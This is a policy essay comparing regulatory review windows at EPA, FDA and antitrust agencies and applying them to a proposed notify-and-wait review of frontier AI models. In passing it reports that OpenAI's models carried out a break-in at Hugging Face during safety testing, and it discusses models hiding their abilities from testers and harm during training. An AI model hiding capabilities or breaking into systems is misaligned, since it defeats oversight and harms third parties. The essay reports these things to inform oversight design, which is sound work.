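Some of the delay comes from the notices themselves. When a company sends missing information late, or changes how much of the chemical it plans to make, EPA often has to redo its risk assessment. EPA studied 94 such cases from 2019 to 2022 and found that staff sometimes reworked the same review several times, which added months. From October 2024 to March 2025, 80 of the 258 risk assessments EPA completed, nearly a third, were rework. At that rate, better notices could save almost as much time as a large increase in staff.

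Companies say EPA is partly responsible for the poor notices. Twelve of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed wanted clearer instructions on what to submit, and one described the process for microbes as "a mysterious black box". By 2023 EPA had not updated its main procedural rules to match the 2016 amendment, because the people who would write the guidance were busy reviewing chemicals. The staff shortage therefore led to worse notices, which took up more staff time.

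EPA's computer systems cause a smaller but persistent delay. In 2022 EPA hired a contractor to modernize the system its reviewers use. More than two years later, GAO reported that officials still called the agency's systems "unstable" and "antiquated". Eight of the 19 manufacturers had run into errors when filing. One spent six weeks fixing them before EPA accepted its notice as complete and started the 90-day clock, so no count of days under review includes those weeks.

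No source measures how many days each cause adds. EPA ranks the staff shortage as the main cause. It has an incentive to do so because it is asking for money, but the figures support the ranking. The two health assessors it had in 2022 would have been a bottleneck even with perfect notices and new computers.

EPA has had some success reviewing simple cases separately, though this has not visibly reduced the number of difficult ones. Companies that make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can apply for an exemption, which has a 30-day review. A backlog of these applications built up after EPA stopped distinguishing them from ordinary notices, an official said in Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*. EPA then gave them a separate process without adding resources, and the number of exemption applications under review, including some smaller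 types, fell from 137 in April 2025 to 112 in August. The number of full notices under review was 427 on both dates.

### The device notice and the two ways of counting days

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a notice named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker has to show that its device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. Until 1990, a company could start selling if it had heard nothing from the FDA after 90 days. Since then it has had to wait for the agency's order. Chemicals law went through the same change a generation later.

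The FDA first takes up to 15 days to check that the notice is complete. Within about 60 days of receiving it, a reviewer either keeps working through any remaining questions with the company or sends a formal request for information, which stops the clock. The company has up to 180 days to answer. The clock then resumes, and the FDA aims to decide by day 90.

Suppose the FDA asks its questions on day 60, the company takes 120 days to answer, and the FDA decides 30 days later. The FDA has used 90 days, but the company has waited 210. If the company had taken the full 180 days to reply, it would have waited 270. The FDA's days are a reasonable measure of how hard the agency is working, but a company planning a release cares about the total.

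The gap between the two counts widened after companies began paying fees for device reviews in fiscal 2003. In return, the FDA accepted performance targets, and from 2008 it had to decide 90 percent of 510(k) notices within 90 days of its own review time. GAO reported in 2012 that the agency was meeting its 510(k) targets. Over the same period, the average total time rose from 100 days for notices filed in fiscal 2005 to 161 days for those filed in 2010. The FDA was asking for additional information on more notices. It blamed poor submissions, while companies complained that reviewers kept changing what they wanted.

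The next agreement between the FDA and the industry, which began in fiscal 2013, addressed both problems. It provided $595 million in fees over five years, enough to hire more than 200 people, and raised the target to 95 percent of notices within 90 FDA days. It also added a shared goal for average total time, since the agency and the companies each control part of it. That goal started at 135 days and fell to 124 by 2017. Total times fell from their 2010 peak, which suggests that the extra reviewers helped. But at about the same time, the FDA became stricter about refusing incomplete notices, and the clock does not run on a notice it has refused.

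The goal for total time later reached 108 days for notices filed in fiscal 2022. The FDA and the industry raised it to 128 days in the agreement that began the next year, after the pandemic had strained the device reviewers. They kept the 90-day target for the FDA's own time. So even a well-funded program with decades of practice plans for the average company to wait about four months for a 90-day review.

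Device companies pay more than $300 million a year in fees, while chemical companies usually pay a few million. The FDA also gets its fees under five-year agreements, so it can hire people with some confidence that it can keep paying them.

### What carries over to frontier models

A frontier AI regulator would receive far fewer filings than either agency. The 60 notices a year in the earlier example are less than a third of what EPA receives and a tiny fraction of the FDA's load. Having fewer notices reduces the total work but makes it harder to organize. EPA gets enough biofuel notices that it designed a single report for them to replace six separate risk assessments. With 60 notices, a regulator would have fewer groups of similar cases and would still need specialists in every danger. It would also be more vulnerable to losing one or two specialists, as EPA was with its health assessors.

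Chemicals and devices should be easier to review than AI models because the methods for reviewing them are settled. EPA has models that predict how a chemical spreads and whom it might harm, and device reviewers can usually compare a product with an earlier one. EPA still missed its deadlines, which is a bad sign for a regulator that would have to invent tests during the review window. Unsettled methods also make each objection easier to dispute. METR's short assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max compared the model with its predecessors, a little like a 510(k) device review, but that method is least reliable for a model that goes well beyond its predecessors.

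AI testers have one large advantage over chemical reviewers because they can test the product itself and get results in days. EPA often has no laboratory data on a new chemical and has to estimate its effects from similar substances, because animal studies can take months or years. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in 14 working days, though not for every danger. The slowest part of a chemical review has no real equivalent in AI, so a regulator with enough testers could plausibly finish much sooner than EPA does.

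A long wait would also do more damage with AI models than with chemicals. A chemical may sell for decades, so a company can absorb a six-month delay. Anthropic replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 after 60 days. If a model waited the 196 days that EPA needed to reach its hazard meeting, the developer would probably have a better model ready before the regulator answered. It might then withdraw the notice and file a new one, and the regulator would have to start again.

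The same pressure should make AI developers answer questions faster than chemical or device companies do. OpenAI sent experts to Washington while CAISI was testing GPT-5.6, which few makers of industrial solvents could do. An AI review might therefore take little longer than the time the regulator itself needs, provided the developer has the information requested. But if the developer had to change the model, the regulator would have to repeat some of its tests, much as EPA redoes its assessment when a company changes its production plans.

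## Merger and drug-trial notices, where silence means consent

US antitrust agencies receive about 2,000 merger notices in an ordinary year and investigate 2% to 3% of them in depth. The FDA's drug center receives a similar number of applications to test new drugs in people, and its reviewers have 30 days to block each trial. In both systems the firm may go ahead if the regulator does nothing, so neither has a backlog like EPA's. When reviewers are short of time, they look less closely, and outsiders may never learn what they missed. Drug-trial review is the better model for AI because FDA officials can stop a trial without going to court, and can do so if they know too little about its risks.

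### Thirty days for a merger

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 applies to mergers above a size threshold, which was $126.4 million in 2025 and rises with the economy. The companies notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, and usually wait 30 days before closing the deal. Before the act, companies often merged before either agency had studied the effects. Even when an agency later showed that a merger was illegal, courts frequently refused to break up the combined company, according to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*.

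In fiscal 2025 the agencies opened initial investigations into 189 mergers, just under 10 percent of those they could have pursued. If an agency needs more than 30 days, it can issue a second request, which demands documents and data. The companies must then wait until 30 days after both have complied. Complying can take six months or more and cost millions of dollars, according to the law firm Mintz's *FTC Promises More Rigorous Merger Reviews* (2021). A merger with a second request can therefore take eight months from filing to closing, four times as long as Anthropic took to replace Opus 5.

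A buyer hoping to avoid a longer investigation can withdraw its notice shortly before the 30 days run out and refile within two business days without paying a new fee. This starts a second 30-day wait and gives the agency 60 days in all. Chemical companies also grant EPA extra time, but they do it because they cannot sell without an answer.

Extra time does not guarantee a decision. A statement the FTC published in 2021 describes a merger that every commissioner had reason to believe was illegal. The companies had voluntarily extended the timing several times, but the FTC did not order them to sell any part of the business.

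To block a merger, an agency normally has to persuade a judge. In August 2025 the FTC sued to stop a takeover in the heart-valve business, and the court issued an injunction against the deal after a hearing of several days. The FTC lost another case it filed that year, over coatings for medical devices, but the lawsuit still led the buyer to sell part of its business. The Justice Department sued in November 2024 to stop UnitedHealth from buying a home-care rival, and the court approved a settlement 13 months later. The agencies took action against 18 deals in fiscal 2025, including two that the companies did not have to report. The 18 include lawsuits, settlements, and deals that the companies changed or abandoned under pressure.

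### The surge of 2021

Merger filings can rise much faster than an agency can hire. Companies reported 57 transactions in May 2020, early in the pandemic, and 575 in November 2021. The FTC had roughly 1,100 employees in 2021, about as many as ten years earlier, and many of them worked on consumer protection rather than mergers.

| Fiscal year | Transactions reported | Second requests | Share given a second request | Early clearances granted, of those requested |
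|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,089 | 61 | 3.0% | 1,107 of 1,507 |
| 2020 | 1,637 | 48 | 3.0% | 861 of 1,133 |
| 2021 | 3,520 | 66 | 1.9% | 417 of 2,124 |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 47 | 1.6% | 5 of 1,345 |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 37 | 2.1% | 0 of 780 |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 59 | 3.0% | 3 of 858 |
| 2025 | 2,006 | 41 | 2.1% | 265 of 911 |

The figures come from the FTC's annual report, which bases the shares on a slightly smaller total that excludes deals the agencies had no power to question further.

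The agencies first stopped granting early clearance (officially "early termination"), which companies with a harmless merger can request so they can close before the 30 days are up. The agencies had been granting about three-quarters of these requests. They suspended the practice in February 2021, calling the suspension temporary, and granted almost no requests until 2025. Early clearance takes staff time because somebody has to check a deal before approving it, while letting the 30 days expire takes none. The shortage therefore did cause some delay, but mostly for companies whose deals raised no concerns, and never for more than the 30 days the law already allowed.

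In August 2021, the FTC announced that a "tidal wave" of filings was straining its ability to investigate before the deadlines (FTC, 2021). The agencies had by then handled more than 2,400 transactions in nine months, more than in any full year since 2000, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The FTC's New "Warning Letter" in Merger Reviews* (2021). For deals it could not finish investigating in time, the FTC began sending the companies a standard letter warning that the investigation remained open and that they would be closing the deal at their own risk. The FTC might later find the merger unlawful and try to undo it, according to an FTC press release.

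The letters took little effort to send, and they made clear that the end of the waiting period was not an approval. But the FTC already had the power to challenge a completed merger, so the letters gave it no new authority. They also left the same staff with more open cases while new notices kept arriving.

It is hard to tell how many harmful mergers got through. From 2016 to 2020 the agencies issued second requests in about 2.8 percent of the cases where they could. At that rate they would have issued about 177 in fiscal 2021 and 2022 combined, but they issued 113. Some of the gap may come from harmful deals that nobody had time to examine. It may also reflect a boom in deals that raised few concerns, and the share of cases with second requests was still low in 2023, when filings had fallen back to normal.

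The FTC tried to keep up at first. It issued 43 second requests in fiscal 2021, up from 23 the year before, while the Justice Department's number fell slightly. In 2022 the FTC issued only 25. Since each investigation can last well over six months, the cases it opened in 2021 probably kept its staff busy for much of the following year. An AI regulator that opened many deep reviews during a busy spring could likewise still be working on them in the autumn.

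The law firm Akin Gump's *Agency Time Report* (2026) found that agencies issued formal statements on only a fraction of the second-request investigations that closed in 2025. When an investigation ends without a statement, the public seldom learns whether the merger was harmless or the agency gave up.

### What the agencies can see in 30 days

Merger reviewers depend on what the companies file. In February 2025 the FTC introduced a longer form that required more information about the deal and the markets involved, so that staff could identify worrying cases within the first 30 days. A federal court in Texas struck it down a year later, and the agencies went back to accepting the old form, which they consider inadequate for modern mergers. An AI regulator could face a similar problem if its law did not specify what a notice must contain.

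This kind of review also depends on honest filings. The Justice Department has accused the investment firm KKR of altering some documents in its merger filings and withholding others. The case is still in court, and the maximum penalty exceeds $650 million. A paper review of an AI model would carry the same risk, and hands-on testing is one of the few ways to check a developer's account independently.

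The share of merger notices that get a deep review is much too low for frontier models. If an AI regulator received 60 notices a year and tested 2 percent of them, it would test about one model a year. Antitrust agencies can work this way because most mergers plainly do little harm to competition. An experienced lawyer can often see that from the companies' names and products, but nobody can judge that quickly whether a new model could help build a weapon.

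### Europe's 25 working days

Under Article 10(6) of the EU Merger Regulation, a large merger also counts as approved if the European Commission misses a review deadline. The first phase lasts 25 working days, or about five weeks, and extends to 35 if the companies offer concessions or a national authority asks to take over the case. If the Commission still has serious doubts, it opens a second phase of 90 working days, which can last up to 125.

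Those figures exclude much of the wait. The first phase starts only when the Commission has a complete notification, so companies usually send a draft first and answer questions about it. The Commission's guidance recommends making contact at least two weeks before filing. In complicated cases the talks often last several months, and neither side has a deadline. Companies accept this because the Commission could otherwise declare their filing incomplete and make them start again.

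The arrangement lets officials learn about the business before the clock starts, and it lets companies fix some problems before a formal decision is due. But the number of reviews finished within 25 working days is a poor measure of how long companies waited. Similarly, the FDA's 90-day figure for medical devices excludes the days the agency spends waiting for answers.

An AI review window in Brussels would probably lead to unofficial talks of this kind, since the AI Office is part of the same Commission and already prefers dialogue to formal requests. The talks could take place while the developer was still training the model. If they began only once the model was finished and lasted several months, they would defeat the purpose of a 30-day window.

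### Thirty days for a drug trial

Before a company or university can give a new drug to people in the United States, it has to send the FDA an investigational new drug application. The application includes the results of laboratory and animal tests, details of how the sponsor makes the drug and a plan for the trial. The sponsor may begin the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency orders a clinical hold.

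The FDA's drug center received 1,960 such applications in 2025, 1,210 of them commercial and the rest for research, according to the FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*. The best figures on first-time holds are from fiscal 2013, when the center received 1,410 initial applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9 percent, on hold within the 30 days. Problems with the drug's chemistry or manufacturing were the most common reason, ahead of flaws in the trial plan and worrying or inadequate animal tests. More than half of the held applications became active within a year.

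Total holds have since risen. The center ordered 380 in fiscal 2022, the most in 12 years, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises*. That number presumably includes holds on trials already under way, so the FDA probably stopped fewer than 380 new applications.

The hold rate also depends on the product. Botanical drugs come from plants and often contain many substances, so they are harder to describe precisely than a single chemical. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* reports that about a quarter of the 739 applications for botanical drugs through 2020 were initially put on hold or withdrawn. Frontier models may well resemble botanical drugs more than ordinary ones, because reviewers have no settled way to describe what a model can do. If an AI regulator received 60 notices a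 year and held between 9 and 25 percent of them, it would order 5 to 15 holds and later have to review each developer's response.

### Why a hold is easier than a lawsuit

The FDA can stop a trial if it would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk. It can also stop one if the application lacks enough information to assess the risk, according to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*. Reviewers therefore don't have to prove that a drug is dangerous. If the animal tests used too low a dose to support the dose planned for people, the sponsor has to do better ones.

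An FTC lawyer has a much harder job, because they must show a court that a merger is likely to reduce competition, with evidence that the companies' own economists will challenge. If the agency runs out of time before it has that evidence, the companies may close the deal.

Clinical holds are also quick to order. The head of the division reviewing the drug usually decides and can give the order by telephone, and a written explanation follows within 30 days. Officials normally try to settle the problem with the sponsor first, unless patients face immediate and serious danger.

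A similar rule would give AI testers more time. If a regulator sets aside ten days of a 30-day window to prepare a decision that could survive in court, testers have about 14 working days. If a senior official could order a hold by telephone and explain it afterwards, they could work until almost the last day. If testers could not get a model to work properly, or found signs that it was hiding its abilities, the official could order a hold on the ground that the risk was still unknown.

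Once the FDA has put a trial on hold, silence no longer means consent. The agency is supposed to answer the sponsor's complete response within 30 days, but the sponsor has to keep waiting even if the agency misses that deadline, under the federal rules published in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. Most trials therefore proceed by default, and sponsors need explicit permission only where the FDA has already found a problem. This combination is attractive for AI because the regulator would have to sign off only on the models it had held.

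An official could abuse such a broad power by ordering a hold because of political pressure, or because staff had not yet read the file. The FDA's rules offer some protection. The agency must give written reasons, and a sponsor who disagrees can ask for reconsideration, take a procedural complaint to an ombudsman or propose that the agency consult outside experts. Anthropic had none of these protections in June 2026, when, by its own account, the government's letter restricting Fable 5 contained no details of the concern.

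Silence is also easier to accept as consent for drug trials because they start small. A first trial usually involves a few dozen people under medical supervision, and the sponsor must file further plans before moving to larger groups. But a new AI model can reach millions of users in its first week. The closest equivalent to a first trial is a limited release to selected partners, like the preview of GPT-5.6, so the 30-day precedent from drug trials fits such a preview much better than a general release.

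### Decisions made just before a deadline

Researchers have most closely studied how deadlines affect regulators' decisions in drug approval, which comes after the trials. The FDA must approve a drug before the company can sell it, so the drug stays off the market if the agency misses its deadline. The evidence is still useful for AI because it concerns experts who must judge a complicated product by a set date.

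Under a 1992 law, drug companies began paying fees for reviews, and in return the FDA agreed to decide 90 percent of applications within a set time. The limit for ordinary drugs was 12 months at first and fell to 10 in 1997, while the limit for priority drugs became six months. No law forces the FDA to meet these limits, but it could lose fee income that pays for reviewers if it misses them. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

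Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published the best-known study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They found that 14 percent of the drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label. The figure for drugs approved at other times was 3 percent.

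The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the drug center, also said the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Fewer than a third of the drugs in the study's data fell into that group, so the two sides probably classified approvals differently.

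In July 2008 Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had also omitted many. The corrected figures were 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 percent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The gap shrank from almost fivefold to threefold. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed cases could change the result noticeably.

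A larger, later study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), first examined when the FDA had approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month limit, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth. Before the limit, the sixth month had been unusually slow for approvals. For ordinary drugs, approvals peaked in the twelfth month under the 12-month limit and in the tenth month under the 10-month limit. This is strong evidence that the deadlines changed the timing of approvals.

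The same study followed 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. This could be because difficult drugs take longer to review and are also riskier. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for a drug's priority status and for how many earlier drugs treated the same disease, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. They suspect that the review suffers most in its last stage, when officials should be working out the label's warnings and how to manage the risks.

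Regulators also seem to rush when no formal deadline is near. Cohen, Gurun and Li found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2020) that December accounts for 15 percent of US drug approvals, almost twice the monthly average, and that approvals also bunch at the ends of months. Approvals by Asian regulators rise similarly before Lunar New Year. Drugs approved in these periods later had more reports of serious side effects. The pattern was worst in Decembers that followed a slow year, which fits the idea that officials hurry to finish pending work.

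Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They note that they cannot measure the benefit to patients who got a useful drug sooner, so the overall effect could be good. The number of reported side effects also depends on how many people take a drug, not just on how dangerous it is.

Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) provide the main evidence on the other side in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*. They found that, apart from priority status and an existing boxed warning, easily measured facts about a review generally did not predict later safety problems. They concluded that reviewers may be unable to see these problems in the data they have before approval. If so, more time with the same data would not help. Co-author Clark Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered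 Carpenter in 2008, so the disagreement is partly between the same people.

Together, the studies give strong evidence that deadlines change when officials decide. Deadlines probably also make some decisions worse, though how much worse is uncertain. Officials face pressure mostly to approve, because a missed deadline shows up at once in the agency's statistics, while a drug's dangers may take years to emerge.

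An FDA reviewer who is still worried about a drug on the last day can miss the deadline and keep the drug off the market. If silence counted as consent, an AI reviewer with the same worry would have to object at once or allow the model's release. AI reviewers would probably give way most often on the conditions of release, such as how strong the safeguards must be, because developers are still adjusting those in the last days.

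### Undoing a release

Regulators can tolerate some missed problems if they can act later. The FDA can suspend a trial already under way, and can end it immediately if it finds a serious danger to health. The FTC can challenge a completed merger, but by then the companies have combined their staff, closed offices and shared their secrets, and competition may be impossible to restore.

An AI model that a developer runs on its own servers is easier to withdraw than a merger is to undo, as Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. A version of the FTC's warning letter could therefore be useful for such models. The regulator would let the release go ahead, tell the developer testing was continuing, and order a withdrawal if the testers found something serious. It would need clear legal power to order the withdrawal, which would not undo harm users had already caused.

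Nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. Once people have downloaded it, they can copy it, remove its safeguards and run it on their own machines, whatever the regulator later decides. If such a model were released because reviewers were too busy to test it, a warning letter would not undo the release. The case for making developers wait for an explicit answer is therefore much stronger for these models than for models that stay on the developer's servers.

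## Ways to make the work fit the window

The quickest way to fit reviews into a fixed window is to do fewer in-depth reviews. A regulator that received 60 notices a year would need 64 people to test every model, but only about 21 if it read every file briefly and tested one model in five. Testing early versions would let it do much of the remaining work before the notice arrives. Outside auditors and foreign partners could take over some tests, though they would draw on the same small group of specialists. Better pay could enlarge that group over several years, at a cost that would be very small for large developers.

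### A short review for every notice, tests for a few

Suppose four people spend five working days on each file, half the time assumed earlier for a full paper review, and testers then spend 160 person-days on each of 12 of the 60 models. The year's work comes to 3,120 person-days, enough to occupy 21 people who spend 75 percent of their time on reviews. CAISI has about that many possible reviewers, but their other duties would have to shrink to a quarter of their time.

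The five days come out of the time for testing.

| Window | Working days | Left after ten calendar days for the decision | Left after a five-day first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 21 | 14 | 9 |
| 60 days | 43 | 36 | 31 |
| 90 days | 64 | 57 | 52 |

Nine working days are fewer than half of the 20 that the EU code suggests. With a 30-day window, testers would have to set up every model on the first day, then drop those that the readers cleared. That would waste some effort but save most of a week for the dangerous models.

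The regulator should use written triggers to choose which models to test, because developers will lobby any official who can choose freely. A plan to publish a model's weights should be one trigger, since nobody can recall them, but only for the more capable of these models. At least seven of the 30 models in Epoch AI's table had downloadable weights, and at that rate 60 notices would include 14 such models, more than the 12 the regulator can test. The regulator should also test a model if the developer's own results put it near a danger threshold, if it clearly surpasses the developer's earlier models, or if the file omits tests for a major danger. The last trigger would have applied to GLM-5.2, whose developer reported no results on cyberattacks.

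Readers could still pass a dangerous model at the first stage, and testers could miss others at the second. If readers sent 80 percent of dangerous models on for testing and testers recognized 90 percent of those, the regulator would catch 72 percent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer runs many versions of its models at once, with different tools and permissions, so a review can correctly find the flagship model safe and miss a riskier version made for a particular customer. The notice should therefore list every version the developer plans to offer.

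Developers would also learn the triggers and write their files to avoid them. Random tests are the usual remedy, but a few tests are unlikely to catch a false file. If two of the 48 untested models were more dangerous than described in their files, five random tests would have a 20 percent chance of finding at least one, and would require about five more testers. The tests would mainly serve to deter false files, which depends on heavy penalties.

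### Testing before the notice arrives

If testers get checkpoints (versions saved during training), they can agree on access, connect their tools and run a first round of tests before the developer files its notice. That leaves the window for checking the final model and making a decision. If testers did 12 of their 20 working days in advance, the remaining eight would just fit within the nine days in the table.

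Testing earlier checkpoints saves days but adds work, because testers have to repeat some tests on the final model. If the repeats took a quarter of the original effort, 12 deep reviews a year would need about three more testers. Testers would also spend time on some checkpoints of models that the developer never releases.

The risk of harm before release is another reason to start early. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. The break-in at Hugging Face supports his argument, since OpenAI's models carried it out during safety testing. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, agrees that earlier testing helps but doubts that anyone can reliably contain a system much smarter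 than its testers.

Early access helps little if testers get too little time or usage. Axios reports that researchers often share a single connection to a model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit, and that some now get days of access instead of weeks. Chan traces these problems to the testers' dependence on the companies' goodwill. A notify-and-wait law could give the regulator its own connection, a fixed usage allowance and a version of the model without safeguards, starting on a set date before filing. This early stage would then have a start date and defined rights, which the pre-notification talks in EU merger cases lack.

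Late changes to the model are the main weakness of this remedy. Brundage and colleagues point out that even giving a model a new tool or loosening one of its filters can alter the risk, and that a finding can become misleading within days. They mention an early tool, stampr-AI, that checks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" through its public connection. A regulator could run such a check at filing and again at release to confirm that the public gets the model the testers saw.

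The law also needs a rule for changes that the developer discloses. If each change restarted the whole window, a developer could lose a month by fixing a fault and would be tempted to leave it alone. It would be better to repeat only the affected tests and allow up to ten extra days for them. Testers should always test the safeguards on the final version, since developers adjust those last.

### Licensed auditors

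Under the draft Great American AI Act, which stalled in Congress, CAISI would license private auditors called independent verification organizations, and every large developer would have to retain one. The auditor would check whether the developer follows its own safety framework and whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. CAISI could revoke a license for a lack of independence or obsolete methods, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. Rep. Trahan's office (2026) explains that the sponsors chose private firms because they consider such firms more agile than a federal regulator.

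The draft would schedule audits by date rather than by release, with the first within a year of enactment and the rest every six months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). A developer could therefore release two models between audits. CAISI could order an extra audit after a substantial modification, and the auditor might have to supplement an earlier report if new information emerged. A notify-and-wait law could go further and require an auditor's report with every notice that meets a trigger for testing.

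The regulator would then read the auditor's report instead of testing the model. If it gave every notice a full paper review at 40 person-days each, it would need 16 people, five fewer than under two-stage review, and someone else would employ the testers. An auditor who stays with a company between releases could also investigate more deeply than a visiting tester. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest typically takes a few weeks and relies heavily on what the company says. The next takes months at least, and includes rerunning some of the company's own tests and looking for models that hide their abilities. An auditor could complete only the lowest level within a 30-day window, unless it began long before the notice.

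Transformer notes that the draft would not require developers to follow their auditors' recommendations. A regulator with the power to object could pressure developers to follow them.

#### Who pays

Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the developer chooses and pays them. California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, allows developers to pay auditors at market rates but forbids tying the payment to the result, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Brundage and colleagues think this kind of rule is necessary but insufficient, because an auditor may still fear losing the next contract. They compare the danger to the rubber-stamping in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Their list of alternatives includes payment by insurers, an industry levy and a fund that the regulator runs, but they don't recommend any yet because there is little evidence on how well these options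 work.

A fund run by the regulator looks best for a review with a deadline, because it would end the financial tie between auditors and developers and let the regulator assign whichever qualified auditor was free that month. For the United States, the Federation of American Scientists also suggests federally funded research centers. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money.

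Anthropic's own June 2026 framework proposes fairly strict terms. It would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer and let them publish concerns about the developer's conduct during the review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

Auditors also face legal risk. A small firm that approves a model could be sued for damage far beyond its fees, so it may turn down the most dangerous models. The draft Act would make auditors immune from claims over losses caused by a model they have audited. Brundage and colleagues favor narrower protection that an auditor keeps only by following good practice. Their design is better because blanket immunity would also protect an auditor who barely examined the model.

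#### Too few auditors

Licensing does not increase the number of testers. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on independent or government safety testing of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, Apollo Research 15 to 20, and UK AISI more than 100 technical staff. These testers already have several clients. METR, for example, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, is a partner of UK AISI, and gives technical help to the EU AI Office.

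Demand for independent audits will rise anyway. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois will require large developers to have one every year from January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the requirement applies to developers with revenue above $500 million. The audits concern compliance with the law, so they would not necessarily include new tests of a model.

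California is also preparing for more auditors. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 gives the state until January 2028 to publish criteria for recognizing expert auditors, but does not require developers to hire one. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts SB 813 as the third state law of its kind, after Connecticut's and Virginia's, though Virginia's only orders a study, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

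Universities are the most promising source of new auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students and professors, who already have many of the technical skills. Until more auditors are trained, requiring an auditor's report with every notice would probably lead to either a queue for auditors or a lot of hasty reports.

### Sharing tests between governments

CAISI and the AI Office could each use six or seven fewer testers by splitting the 12 deep reviews between them, according to the earlier estimate. CAISI already has an agreement with UK AISI to share research and model testing, Transformer reports, and the two have published joint results on Kimi K3. A wider group that included the European Commission, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom announced a joint test of AI agents in July 2025. Brundage and colleagues do not list the United States among the nine participants.

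The legal obstacles begin with how each body gets access. CAISI and UK AISI rely on agreements with developers, which usually include strict confidentiality terms. The AI Office, by contrast, can compel access and fine a company. A developer may be less open with CAISI if CAISI's results could be used as evidence in Brussels. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing that shared results may support a decision on a release but not a fine, though European legislators might well refuse.

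Export controls can also interrupt shared reviews. The directive of 12 June barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which on its face included British government testers. If the US government issued a similar directive during a shared review, its partners would lose access to the model partway through their tests.

Secrecy limits what the agencies can tell each other about hacking, where they have the most to share. The June order classifies the American cyber tests and the threshold for passing them. The National Security Agency could tell a close ally that a model had failed without saying why, but the AI Office could hardly defend an objection in court without knowing the reason. More of the work on biology and loss of control could stay unclassified.

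Sharing test software would avoid many of these problems, because it reveals nothing about a developer's model and can happen when no notice is pending. It would also reduce the number of people each body needs to build tests. But a flaw in a shared test would mislead every government at once, so each should keep a few private tests and rerun a sample of its partners' tests to check the results.

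Governments could also share secure computers. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, which foreign spies would try to steal. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that a cluster for such work would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, and suggests that CAISI use Energy Department laboratories in the meantime.

### Fees and salaries

Fifty extra testers would cost $17.5 million a year, using IFP's figure of about $350,000 each. With CAISI's 20 or so possible reviewers, there would be about 70 people, enough to test all 60 models under the staffing formula. If ten large developers split the cost equally, each would pay $1.75 million a year, or 0.35 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. If developers paid by notice instead, the fee would be about $292,000 per notice.

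The true cost would be somewhat higher. With IFP's allowances for overhead, contracts and computing, 50 testers would cost nearly $23 million. The $350,000 figure is also based on a flat salary of $195,200, which IFP acknowledges is too low for senior technical staff. If the average salary were $300,000 and other costs rose in proportion, 50 testers would cost $27 million before those allowances and about $35 million with them, which is more than the administration has requested for all of CAISI in 2027.

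More funding alone would not let CAISI pay such salaries, because most federal employees are paid on a fixed scale. IFP points to existing exceptions for senior scientists. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the draft Act would let CAISI pay critical technical experts above the scale and charge fees to auditors and large developers. A yearly fee would be safer than a charge per notice, since EPA's experience suggests that filings can fall as fees rise. Device user fees show that multi-year funding helps an agency hire.

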